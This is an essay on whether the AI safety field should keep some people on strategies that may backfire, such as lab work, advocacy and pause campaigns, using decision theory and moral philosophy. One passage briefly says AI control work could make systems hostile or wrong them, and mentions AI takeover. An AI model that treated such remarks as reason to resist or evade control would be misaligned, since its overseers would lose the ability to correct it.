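# Should the AI safety field keep some people on strategies that may do harm, when each person would avoid them?

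## What is in dispute?

AI safety is the effort to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The risks that most worry people who do this work include humans losing control of powerful AI systems, a small group using them to seize power, and someone using them to engineer a pandemic. The field consists of the people, organisations and funders who work on these problems. It is small. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd counts only thousands of people working full-time on the measures he recommends, compared with more than 100,000 working to bring about powerful AI sooner. The field also has no central authority to assign tasks, and some people in it pursue strategies that work against each other.

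Some AI safety strategies might do more harm than good, and well-informed people cannot agree whether they do. These are sign-uncertain strategies. One natural response is individual exclusion, which means deciding not to do, fund or recommend such a strategy. If everyone in the field did this, the strategy would disappear from it. The dispute is over whether the field would then be worse off, and whether it should therefore keep some people on strategies that each person, deciding alone, would avoid.

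### Three strategies that could go either way

Lab engagement means trying to make AI safer by working for, advising, evaluating or cooperating with the companies that build the most capable models. These companies have stronger models, more computing power and more information than outsiders, so a safety researcher may do better work inside one. But most jobs there, including those in marketing and fundraising, help the company build powerful AI sooner, which leaves everyone less time to make it safe. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours weighs both effects in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) and gives its recommendation as "it's complicated".

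Public advocacy means telling the public and politicians about the risks in the hope that they demand action. Alarm creates political pressure, which may lead companies and governments to accept safety measures they would otherwise have refused. But alarm can also turn people against the cause, particularly once a rival camp sees AI safety as its opponents' cause.

A pause campaign is organised pressure to halt or slow the development of more capable AI. A slowdown would give more time for research and for rules. Todd thinks that even one extra year could reduce the risks significantly if it came when AI starts to speed up its own improvement. But a pause could also do harm. If companies stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, unused computing power builds up, and developers can make years of progress in one jump when the pause ends. Researchers then get little time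 with the intermediate models, which resemble dangerous systems closely enough to be worth studying but are not yet dangerous themselves. 80,000 Hours describes this possibility, usually called a hardware overhang.

### No part of the field is exempt

Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, gives reasons to doubt that a cautious person can avoid the risk of harm by choosing pure research over politics or company jobs.

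Governance work can produce bad regulation or make conflict between great powers more likely. It also has to take a position on how widely AI should be distributed, and concentrating it makes authoritarian rule easier, while dispersing it makes misuse easier. Technical research indirectly affects these political outcomes too, and it can speed up AI development. People have raised that last worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, and more recently about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they try to, could make those systems hostile, and could wrong them if they have interests that matter morally. Work that prevents a takeover by AI may also make a takeover by humans more likely, which might be worse.

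Schmied worries that even recruiting and training people could do harm, because a larger and more professional field could lose some of its honesty and good judgment, and its trainees and money can end up advancing AI capabilities. AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products the field now worries about. Research that is not useful can also do harm if it persuades people that someone has the problem under control.

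Schmied describes how any AI safety strategy could do harm, but he doesn't estimate the size of these effects, so his list doesn't show that harm is likely in any particular case. He guesses, very tentatively, that there is about a 60% chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far.

Holden Karnofsky is more pessimistic about the odds. He co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and has since joined Anthropic. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he uses alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, as his example. A promising technique might draw people away from another approach that would have worked, and then fail. For people who want to improve the very long-run future, he puts the odds that a given project helps at "worse than 51/49". His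 interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought the odds for some technical work were nearer 60/40 if one asks only how it will look in 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky largely accepted that a narrower aim permits more confidence, so part of the uncertainty about whether a project helps or harms comes from how far ahead one tries to look.

If possible net harm were enough to exclude a strategy, the whole field would have to close. Anyone who wants to exclude only some strategies needs a more precise test.

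### Expected value and four kinds of uncertain sign

Odds of 51 to 49 do not settle whether a project is worth doing, because they leave out how large the good and the harm would be. Expected value brings the two together: it is the sum of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected value is

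0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2.

Now suppose that the harm, if it comes, would be 20 units:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

The campaign is still more likely to help than to hurt, yet its expected value has become negative.

When people say that a strategy has an "uncertain sign", they may mean any of four things.

1. Harm is possible, but expected value is positive. This is the first version of the campaign, at +2. Karnofsky places his own work here. He thinks AI safety a great cause to work in, and he told 80,000 Hours that he has to live with the possibility that his ultimate impact will be negative.

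2. Expected value is negative. This is the second version, at −2. Such a verdict need not rest on incompetence or bad luck. Wei Dai, whom Anthony DiGiovanni excerpts in *Quotes*, a compilation of recent remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, argues that some successful research has low or even negative expected value. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to release a system while a safety problem that they understand remains open. Solving that problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they do not understand. Someone who accepts the argument is in situation 2 with respect to that research, however well the researchers do it.

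3. Credences are too imprecise to give expected value a sign. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Credences are imprecise when the evidence does not single out one number and a person holds a range instead. Let the campaign's good and bad outcomes be 10 units each, and let its chance of success lie anywhere from 40% to 60%. Its expected value then lies anywhere from −2 to +2, and nothing in the evidence picks out a point between them. DiGiovanni thinks much of AI safety is like this. In *Quotes* he doubts that anyone can weigh the backfire effects against the benefits finely enough to call an intervention positive or negative without being arbitrary, and he adds that there are presumably further effects, good and bad, which nobody has yet thought of.

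4. People disagree, each with a definite view. One colleague gives the same campaign a 70% chance of success and gets +4; another gives it 30% and gets −4. Neither is unsure of the sign. The uncertainty appears only when someone looks at the two of them together.

Lab engagement is a clear case of situation 4. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the result would be bad on balance. He has an interest in that conclusion, since he works at Anthropic and his wife co-founded it. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes instead that work at the leading labs is irresponsible on balance, because nobody can know at what point larger models become catastrophically dangerous. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked people whose work it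 respects about taking jobs that advance AI capabilities, and printed eleven replies to show how widely their views ranged.

Further discussion does not reliably close such gaps. In a later interview that DiGiovanni also excerpts, Wiblin says that similarly informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. People near 50% may accept a dangerous concentration of power to keep AI under control, while people near 0.1% think the same policy creates far more risk than it removes.

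The situations can overlap, because one describes a group and the others can describe a single person. An onlooker who gives equal weight to the colleagues at 70% and 30% gets 50% and an expected value of exactly zero. An onlooker who sees no reason to trust either figure, or their average, may end up with a range, which is situation 3.

Whether the field should keep people on a strategy depends on the situation. In situation 1, someone who only maximises expected value has no reason to refuse, so the question arises only for people who refuse on other grounds, such as not wanting to cause harm. In situation 2, a defender of the strategy has to identify a benefit that appears only in combination with other people's work. In situation 3, there is no verdict to follow, and the question is whether a mix of strategies can be good when nobody can say that the individual strategies are good. In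 situation 4, the strategy already has willing supporters, and the open question is how far everyone else should fund them, tolerate them or try to stop them.

### Leave them out, or keep some people on them

One position is that nobody in the field should pursue strategies that might do more harm than good, partly because estimates of their value are unreliable. 80,000 Hours, in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, advises people to rule out, where they can, any option that might do great harm, and then pick the most promising of the rest. An option with large benefits and large harms is worth taking only if the person has the details of the estimate right, and the estimate is probably wrong. A conspicuous failure can also damage the reputation of everyone working nearby or commit a young field to a course that it can't easily leave. 80,000 Hours thinks AI policy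 and strategy may be the riskiest of all the areas it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and the work involves groups with conflicting interests.

One view is that a project should not go ahead if a significant minority of informed colleagues still expects it to do significant harm after discussing it. Applied across the whole field, that test would probably rule out most pause campaigns and much lab engagement. On this view, considering the field as a whole doesn't change the conclusion, because a good reason for each person to avoid a project is also a good reason for a hundred people to avoid it. The difficulty, which 80,000 Hours concedes, is that the options with the most upside often have the biggest downsides too.

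The opposite position starts from what the group as a whole should do. In *Doing good together*, 80,000 Hours criticises what it calls single-player thinking, in which each person takes everyone else's choices as fixed and looks for the best thing to add. It writes mainly for effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, which overlaps with the AI safety field. It argues that members of such a community should think of it as more like a single agent, work out the best spread of people across the available opportunities, and then each move the community towards that spread. The spread would include approaches of doubtful value, partly because everyone else can use what one person learns from trying them.

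Karnofsky reasons this way about where safety-minded people should work. He told 80,000 Hours that out of every ten talented ones, perhaps eight or nine should join the most responsible company and one or two should go where such people are scarce. This recommendation is about how to divide the group, so none of the ten can follow it by asking which employer is best. He also accepted that doubling every kind of safety work at once would have better odds than a single project, because separate efforts do not all go wrong together.

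The strongest form of the argument for keeping some people on these strategies is that dropping them carries its own risk, because the field then depends entirely on the strategies that remain. If those rest on mistaken assumptions, nobody will have been working on anything else. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) made an early version of this argument for technical work, saying that at least one research team is more likely to be right if the teams start from different assumptions.

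Krakovna, however, was considering research that might prove useless. A useless project wastes the time and money spent on it, whereas a harmful one also undoes what other people have achieved. Similarly, in *Doing good together*, 80,000 Hours urges people towards areas whose effectiveness is uncertain, but on risky actions it tells them to follow the median view and, unless they have very strong reasons, to avoid what others think is negative. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, an online reply to one research group's plans, proposes a middle course of making many bets, limiting the possible damage from each, and accounting for uncertainty about whether a bet will help or harm when choosing which to make. The two sides disagree about whether the case for a spread of bets still holds when some of them can do real damage.

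### A mix that someone chose and a mix that arose

The field portfolio is the whole mix of strategies pursued across the AI safety field. An investment portfolio has an owner who can sell one holding and buy another, but the field has no owner. Its mix results from separate choices, such as an engineer joining a company, a campaigner starting a protest group or a donor backing a research institute, each for their own reasons. A large funder comes closest to being an owner, because it can choose a mix for the part of the field that it pays for. The main example is Coefficient Giving, which supplies most effective altruist funding, according to 80,000 Hours.

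The AI safety field contains both safety staff at AI companies and people campaigning to halt those companies' work, but this is no evidence that anyone judged the combination to be a good one. The two groups may be in situation 4, each acting on its own view and regretting what the other does. Because nobody is in charge of the field, what it means to "keep" people on a strategy depends on who is doing it. A funder can pay them, while everyone else can only recommend the work, tolerate it or decline to obstruct it. The effect of refusing a strategy also depends on who refuses. When one engineer turns down a company job, the company hires someone else, but when the largest funder turns down a strategy, the field may lose it altogether.

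## Why would someone refuse a strategy and still want others to pursue it?

People sometimes refuse a strategy for reasons that have nothing to do with whether it makes the world better or worse. A pacifist may refuse to carry a rifle and still hope his country wins the war, because his refusal concerns only what he does himself. Someone who thinks the war is a disaster can't hope for more volunteers, because that objection is a reason for everyone to stay out. Similarly, an objection to lab engagement or a pause campaign is a reason for everyone to avoid it only if the objection is that the strategy makes the world worse.

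### Protecting one's own record

Take again the campaign with a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected value is +2. A person may still refuse to run it because she couldn't bear to be the one who made things worse. Suppose she gives each unit of harm that she causes twice the weight of a unit of good. The campaign then scores

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 × 10 = −2,

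and she stays away. The likely effects on the world are the same as before, and someone who cares only about those effects still wants the campaign to go ahead.

In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues call this attitude difference-making risk aversion. A person is averse to risk in some quantity if she prefers a sure amount of it to a gamble with the same average. Here the quantity is the difference she makes, or how much better or worse things go if she acts than if she does nothing. She could instead be averse to risk in how well the world goes overall, whoever is responsible. This might lead her to support a strategy with a small chance of preventing a catastrophe, even though her own contribution would almost certainly have no effect.

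A coin toss adapted from theirs shows how far the two attitudes can diverge. The figures give the value of the world after each choice:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 22 |

Option B is better for the world, because it offers even chances of 10 and 22, while A offers even chances of 10 and 20. But her own contribution is a certain 10 under A and either 0 or 22 under B. If she scores contributions by their square roots, a common way to model risk aversion, A scores √10 ≈ 3.16 and B scores ½ × √22 ≈ 2.35, so she chooses A. Greaves and colleagues conclude that her preference can't be purely benevolent, because a purely benevolent person would always prefer the better prospect for the world. They suspect that people who choose this way want their own lives to have meaning. They don't call the preference immoral, since benevolence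 may not be the only thing that matters.

The attitude has a counterpart for unknown probabilities. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on an urn with 100 balls in unknown proportions. This is ambiguity aversion, and difference-making ambiguity aversion is the same dislike applied to the good one does oneself. Take the version of the campaign whose chance of success is so unclear that its expected value lies anywhere from −2 to +2. One rule that Greaves and colleagues describe takes a weighted average of the best and worst figures in the range. Someone who puts three quarters of the weight on the worst figure gets

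0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−2) = −1,

which is below the zero she gets by doing nothing.

Neither attitude gives her a reason to want a colleague to stop. If he runs the campaign and it fails, the failure goes on his record. She even has a reason not to interfere. *Better difference-making views*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the point that talking someone out of risky work is itself risky, because any good the work would have done becomes a loss that the persuader caused. If she talks her colleague out of the campaign, there is a 60% chance that she has cost the world 10 units and a 40% chance that she has spared it 10. With harm at double weight, the conversation scores

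0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 × 10 = −8,

far worse than the −2 for running the campaign herself. Recruiting him, or paying him to do what he otherwise wouldn't, also scores −2. She may therefore hope that he does it, but she should neither encourage nor discourage him.

The essay counts this against the attitude, since it favours whatever people are already doing. It also favours doing nothing in general, because almost any act might backfire in an unforeseen way. Someone who applied it consistently would have trouble justifying any work on AI safety, including work that looks cautious.

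The field might be averse to risk in the difference it makes as a whole. People do care about the record of a movement they belong to, and would hate to learn that its years of effort had made things worse. When several people each protect their own record, the result can be certain to be worse than one they could have achieved together. Greaves and colleagues grant that caring about a shared record avoids this problem within the group, but they ask why the group should stop at any particular boundary. If the AI safety field should care about its joint record, it is hard to see why that record should leave out sympathetic officials or company engineers, and once everyone is included, the concern is simply for how the world goes. It is also not obvious what would count as the field doing nothing, which is the baseline for measuring its difference. The natural candidate is a world in which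 nobody ever worried about AI, but nobody knows what that world would look like.

### Being unable to weigh the effects

In January 2025 Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, including any that might result from conflict between AI systems. For six years he had treated this as the most important thing in the world, but he had come to think that nobody could tell whether such work reduced or increased total expected suffering. The three researchers on the Center's conceptual team, including DiGiovanni, had reached a similar view, but the other staff and the board had not.

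Clifton went to work part-time for Polaris Ventures, a funder, to lead its grantmaking on animal welfare and help with its AI grants. He wrote that he still valued his colleagues succeeding by their own epistemic standards, and he planned to keep contributing to their community. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took his arguments seriously but remained convinced that the work should continue.

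His reason was cluelessness, which means being unable to say whether an act is better, worse or equally good in expectation, because too many of its long-run effects are unknown. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), separates simple sources of cluelessness from complex ones and thinks the simple ones are not a problem. For example, almost any act changes the timing of other people's days and so, eventually, which people are born, with enormous consequences that nobody can foresee. Greaves thinks we can ignore these consequences because, with no reason to expect them to favour one act over another, we can treat them as equally likely to favour either. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects this distinction and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

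*Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* quotes Hilary Greaves's three conditions for complex cluelessness: there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another, there are reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons. A pause campaign fits these conditions well. It might win time for safety research or create a hardware overhang, and these possibilities don't cancel out merely because both exist.

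An orthodox Bayesian, who holds that a rational person has a precise probability for everything, will say we should make a best guess about each effect and add up the guesses. Clifton and his co-authors think any such guess would be arbitrary. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) instead uses imprecise credences, which are ranges of probabilities. One act is then at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high on every probability in the range.

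*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2020) combines imprecise credences with the maximality rule, which permits any option unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. Together, these make it hard to show that one ought to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bednets that save children's lives, rather than to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children.

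Kollin and colleagues put the case into numbers. The version here widens one of their ranges slightly, so that the long-run comparison really is open. Saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. For future generations, the outcome is worth −100 if population growth and other knock-on effects exhaust the world's resources and +50 if they don't. After a gift to Make-A-Wish, the chance of exhaustion is 30%, so the gift has an expected value of

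1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6.

After a gift for bednets, the chance lies anywhere from 20% to 80%. At the two ends the gift is worth

10 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 50 = 30

and

10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60.

Since 6 lies between these figures, neither gift is better under every probability, so the maximality rule permits both. Saving a life no longer has a clear advantage because of effects that nobody can estimate.

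Most people feel that one should choose the bednets anyway. Kollin and colleagues try to justify this by bracketing: setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding on the rest. In the example, one leaves out future generations and compares 10 with 1. The simplest version drops every beneficiary for whom the comparison is unclear and adds up the effects on the others. Kollin and colleagues prefer a version based on the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear, because the simple version can lead one to choose an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse.

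Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. A person with circular preferences might make a series of trades that each look like an improvement and end up worse off than he started. Kollin and colleagues answer that he can avoid this by first ruling out plans that ordinary expected-value reasoning would reject at some later step, then bracketing only among the rest.

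People who will exist only under one option raise a further difficulty. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a competition essay, defends the simpler version. Clifton, one of the judges, found the case for that version compelling but asked what it implies about a happy person who will exist only if we choose A. If she counts in favour of A, so does everyone like her. Adding up all these possible people may bring back the uncertainty that bracketing was supposed to remove.

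Bracketing usually favours helping beings who are alive now or soon will be, because we tend to know less about effects further ahead. Clifton gives this as one reason he now favours animal welfare over his former work, though he thinks it is hard to make bracketing theoretically satisfying. His other reason is that considerations besides consequences might favour fighting the worst injustices now under way. Bracketing may still support some AI safety work. Someone who ignores everything after the next few decades might agree with Wiblin that some technical research has 60/40 odds of helping. Bracketing gives less support to lab engagement and pause campaigns, because informed people disagree even about their effects over the next ten years.

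Not everyone accepts that we are so ignorant. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Kollin and colleagues quote, doubt that any reasonable range of probabilities includes one on which spending $100 on work against AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives in expectation. Kollin and colleagues find this overconfident. They argue that even if we know human extinction would be bad, we don't know which of our actions make it less likely. Research on dangerous pathogens may help someone build a weapon, and warnings about a catastrophe may attract people who want to cause one. This is a strong objection to treating the low end of the range as a small benefit, since the disputed strategies may do more harm than good. It is a weaker argument that we are clueless about everything, because listing ways an action could backfire doesn't show that they are likely enough to match the benefits.

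*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* objects that if we can never justify one act over another, we can't justify learning more about the question either. DiGiovanni's reply, quoted in the essay, is that studying a topic changes which strategies come to mind and might lead someone to attempt a worse one. The essay says this can happen, but probably not often enough to make learning no better than a random choice. It seems right to want an explanation of why learning would fail here when it helps in almost every other part of life.

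If cluelessness is correct, it applies to the field as much as to Clifton, because the range of probabilities comes from the evidence, and a hundred people with the same evidence have the same range. But under the maximality rule, cluelessness doesn't forbid any strategy. Clifton lost his reason to do the work but gained no reason to stop anyone else, so he could wish his colleagues well without contradicting himself. The question for the field is whether a combination of strategies can be more clearly good or bad than its parts.

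If the same evidence permits different people to hold different credences, Clifton's colleagues may reasonably have a narrower range of credences than he does and see a benefit where he sees none. His cluelessness would then explain why he left, but give them no reason to leave.

### Odds just above even

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* presents Clifton and Karnofsky as troubled for similar reasons, but they made opposite decisions, and their uncertainty differs. Karnofsky still puts a probability on whether a project will help. He told 80,000 Hours that this probability falls towards "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny positive amount, as one learns about more considerations. He nevertheless thinks AI safety is probably the most important cause to work on, though not by orders of magnitude.

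The arithmetic explains how such a small edge can be enough. If a project has probability *p* of doing *S* units of good and otherwise does *S* units of harm, its expected value is

*p* × *S* − (1 − *p*) × *S* = (2*p* − 1) × *S*.

At *p* = 50.5% and *S* = 1,000, the project's expected value is +10. A person who maximises expected value should treat it as equal to a guaranteed 10 units, even though it is almost as likely to hurt as to help. With stakes as large as those Karnofsky has in mind, a project only slightly more likely to help than to hurt can be worth more than a safe one that does modest good.

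It is also fragile. If the possible harm were 3% larger than the possible good, the expected value would be

0.505 × 1,000 − 0.495 × 1,030 ≈ −5.

Clifton's difficulty arises because someone who can't justify 50.5% over any other figure between 49% and 52% gets an expected value anywhere from −20 to +40, even with equal stakes. Karnofsky says a good deal about why the odds are close to even, but much less about why they are above even. When Wiblin pressed him, he agreed that people have some ability to tell helpful work from harmful work, which would put the average project above 50%. Whether to follow Karnofsky or Clifton depends largely on how much of that ability one thinks people have.

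Karnofsky also points out that AI is not the only field where it is hard to know whether an action does more good than harm. He thinks even giving out bednets would be close to 50/50 if judged by its effects on all future generations. For someone who wants a smaller but more reliable benefit, he suggests working on farm animal welfare or global poverty. This advice is about what a person can live with, and it leaves AI safety to people who can tolerate the chance of having done harm.

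### A duty not to cause harm

Many people believe it is worse to do harm than to allow it. On this view, a doctor may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs, even though more people die if the doctor refuses. Philosophers call such a rule a constraint. It differs from risk aversion because it would hold even if the doctor knew exactly what would follow.

Bernard Williams gave two examples in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In one, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives, and a traveller named Jim can save nineteen of them if he shoots one himself. In the other, George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal.

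George is in much the same position as a safety researcher with an offer from an AI company. On a purely consequentialist view he should accept, because refusing would only speed up the research. Williams objected to the idea that George is just as responsible for what other people do when he stands aside as for what he does himself. He didn't claim that refusing would have better results. A person's deepest commitments make him who he is, and Williams thought that demanding George drop them whenever doing so would have better results was an attack on his integrity. He thought Jim, however, probably should shoot, though not simply because nineteen is more than one. Greaves and colleagues note that most philosophers agree that Jim should shoot, while many hold that he has very strong moral reasons not to.

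Applied to AI safety, the constraint needs limits. If it forbade every risk of harm, it would forbid driving a car and, as Schmied's list suggests, every branch of the field. Its defender has to say how likely the harm must be, how directly the person must cause it, and whether the person must intend it. A weapons chemist makes the weapon, while a researcher who tests a company's models contributes to harm, if at all, through later decisions by executives, customers and rival firms. Many versions of the constraint treat harm through other people's free choices as less serious, so they forbid building dangerous systems more clearly than they forbid evaluating them.

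*Better difference-making views* criticizes the impulse to avoid causing harm oneself, which it says looks like an effort to keep one's own hands clean at the expense of the people the outcome affects. But it also allows that people who respect the constraint may produce better results in practice, because those who override ordinary moral rules for the greater good often miscalculate. It gives the example of people who committed financial fraud intending to give the money away. A rule against causing harm could therefore be useful to the field even if there is no duty to avoid causing harm.

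The constraint does not give a group a shared aim. Liam Murphy, whom Greaves and colleagues quote, observes that a constraint against killing gives each person the aim of not killing, rather than of keeping the number of killings low. I can refuse to help build a dangerous system without thinking that my refusal makes the world better. But a constraint that forbids me to take the job also forbids anyone else in the same position to take it.

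Integrity is personal in a stronger sense. In Williams's story, George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with research on such weapons, so if she were the chemist, she could take the job without betraying any commitment of her own. Similarly, a researcher who would betray his own commitments by joining an AI company may recognise that a colleague would not, and think no worse of her for joining.

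### Believing that the strategy does harm

The simplest reason to refuse a strategy is a belief that it does more harm than good. That reason applies no matter who pursues the strategy. Someone who thinks pause campaigns provoke a backlash that makes regulation less likely has the same reason to regret a colleague's campaign as to avoid running her own. She should not fund or recommend the colleague's campaign, and she has some reason to argue against it.

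Someone who thinks a strategy does harm can want others to pursue it only if she thinks it does harm in some circumstances and good in others. She may think it does harm when she is the one doing it. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had heard many stories of people who did great safety work and badly annoyed somebody who mattered. A blunt person might therefore stay out of lab engagement and be glad that tactful people take it up. Or she may think there is already too much of the strategy, so that one more campaigner would do harm although the first ten did good. She may also think it does harm alone but good in combination with something else.

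Someone who expects a strategy to do harm may respect colleagues who disagree. If their disagreement moves her, she should change her estimate of the strategy's effect. If her new estimate is near zero or spans a wide range, she is uncertain and no longer believes that the strategy does harm. If she has given their views full weight and still expects harm, she can admire their sincerity, but she has no reason to want them to carry out the strategy.

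### Hoping, advising and paying

Someone who refuses a strategy can still hope that another person pursues it, choose not to stop them, advise them to do it, or pay them to do it. Each step involves the person who refused more deeply, and different reasons for refusing rule out different steps.

Most reasons for refusing a strategy still allow someone to hope that others pursue it. The nineteen captives can hope that Jim shoots, and so can a bystander who could never pull the trigger. Williams's view of responsibility also allows George to stand aside, because if he isn't answerable for everything he fails to prevent, he has no general duty to stop the other chemist from taking the job.

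Paying others to do the work is much harder to defend under a constraint. A man who hires a killer is guilty even though he never touched the gun. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a harm when they intentionally take part in what others do to cause it, even if their own part made no difference to the result. On his principle, neither George nor a donor could excuse himself by saying that someone else would have taken the job or paid for it. So if a donor believes that everyone has a duty not to work on a certain project, it is wrong for him to fund it. It is also wrong for him to advise someone to work on it, since he would be urging her to do what he thinks she must not do.

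Someone who refuses a strategy to preserve his integrity has more freedom to support others who pursue it. He can advise a friend to take a job that would betray his commitments but not hers. He may even contribute money, though at some point the project becomes partly his, and his involvement will again conflict with the commitment that kept him out.

Clifton's position is consistent by this test, because he had no duty to avoid work on the long-run future and did not believe it did harm. He could therefore help with the handover and with grants on AI, while giving the lead on a new programme to a cause he had somewhat more reason to support.

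A policy that is right for each person may still be wrong for the group. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described two children who each face a smaller harm and a greater one. Each parent can save their own child from the smaller harm or the other parent's child from the greater. If both parents look after their own child, as parents ordinarily should, both children suffer the greater harm. This happens because ordinary morality gives each parent a different aim. A duty not to do harm oneself also gives each person a different aim, so a field whose members all obey it can allow more harm than necessary.

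Parfit also warned against judging acts only one at a time. He thought an act that makes no difference by itself could be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do great harm. Considering acts together can give reasons both for and against engaging with AI labs. A hundred engineers may each be right that the company would replace them, yet together provide skills it could not have found elsewhere. But if a hundred safety researchers refuse to work there, each expecting someone else to watch over the company's models, nobody may be left to do it.

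Differences of belief can produce the same pattern among people who want the same thing. Greaves and colleagues show this with two friends who disagree about which of them would do good by going to a certain restaurant alone and which would do harm. Suppose one donor thinks lab engagement is worth +4 and a pause campaign −4, and another thinks the reverse. Each can fund either their favourite or security research, which both think is worth +1. Whatever the other does, each expects to add 4 by funding their favourite and only 1 by funding the research, so both fund their favourites. The field then contains both disputed strategies, and each donor puts the total at 4 − 4 = 0. If both had funded the research, the field would contain neither strategy and each donor would put the total at 2, so both would have preferred that outcome.

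### Whether the field can have reasons of its own

Saying that the field should do what no individual member may do could mean two things, which Greaves distinguishes. The collectivist claim is that some groups are agents in their own right, so we can't fully describe what they should do by describing what their members should do. The coordination claim is only that some of the best ways of doing good require several people to plan together. Greaves accepts the need for coordination but denies that an account containing only individual agents leaves out anything fundamental.

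She is surely right about the AI safety field. An organisation with a board and a decision-making procedure can have a policy that its own director rejects, as the Center on Long-Term Risk did when Clifton left. The field has no such procedure, so "the field should keep some people on lab engagement" has to mean that particular people should do the work, fund it, recommend it or leave it alone. 80,000 Hours urges people to think of their community as more like a single agent. The useful part of that advice is that each person should consider what the others are doing and what they could arrange together.

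The field has no record or moral integrity of its own to protect. A person may refuse a strategy because she is averse to risk in her own contribution, accepts a constraint against causing harm, or wants to keep her integrity, but none of these reasons shows that the mix of strategies would be better without it. A well-founded belief that the strategy does harm does show this, unless the harm depends on who does the work or how much of it is done. On most interpretations, cluelessness about a strategy's effects leaves everyone unable to judge whether it should be pursued.

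A large funder, however, makes decisions and has a reputation, and its staff may dread causing harm as much as anyone else. If it turns down pause campaigns because it expects them to backfire, other donors should take its evidence seriously, but they learn nothing about the campaigns if it just doesn't want a failed one among its grants.

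## Can a field gain from bets that each member would refuse?

Pooling risk means combining many uncertain ventures so that good and bad luck partly cancel out. A merchant who owns one ship may lose everything in a storm, but someone with small shares in a thousand ships on different routes can predict her losses fairly well, because a few ships sink and most arrive. If the risks of safety projects can be pooled in the same way, the field might gain from a hundred projects even though nobody would want to be responsible for any one of them.

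### Two cautious rescuers

Greaves and colleagues describe an example, "Anticorrelated altruistic risks", in which caution is certain to make things worse. Rio and Renzo each choose between two ways of saving lives. Safe saves two lives for certain but does a small harm, as bad as losing *x* lives. Risky has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. The two Risky projects depend on the same event in opposite ways, as if a single coin toss made Rio's succeed on heads and Renzo's on tails. If both men choose Risky, exactly one project succeeds.

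The table gives the total good done. Where a cell holds two figures, each has a chance of one half.

| | Rio does nothing | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renzo does nothing | 0 | 2 − *x* | 0 or 4 |
| Renzo chooses Safe | 2 − *x* | 4 − 2*x* | 2 − *x* or 6 − *x* |
| Renzo chooses Risky | 0 or 4 | 2 − *x* or 6 − *x* | 4 |

Suppose both men have difference-making risk aversion, meaning each would give up some expected benefit to be surer of his own contribution. Let *x* be 0.5, and let each man score his contribution by its square root. Safe has a score of √1.5 ≈ 1.22, and Risky has an expected score of ½ × √4 = 1. Neither man's choice affects the other's contribution, so both choose Safe, and the total is 3. If both had chosen Risky, the total would have been 4 however the coin fell.

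Each man avoided a risk that existed only in his own record. If Rio were instead averse to risk in the total, he would see that when Renzo chooses Risky, he can make the total certain by choosing Risky too. He might still need to talk to Renzo first, because if he expects Renzo to choose Safe, he does slightly better with Safe when *x* is as small as 0.1 and he scores the total by its square root. But once each expects the other to choose Risky, neither has a reason to switch to Safe.

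### When the preferences are to blame

Well-meaning people can get bad results just because they fail to coordinate. Two friends who can't phone each other, for example, may go to different restaurants and miss lunch together. Greaves and colleagues define strong collective defeat to separate mishaps like this from failures that come from what people want. The definition uses two technical terms. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium if nobody would prefer to change their own choice while the others keep theirs. One combination statewise dominates another if it is at least as good however the uncertain facts turn out, and better in at least one case that could happen.

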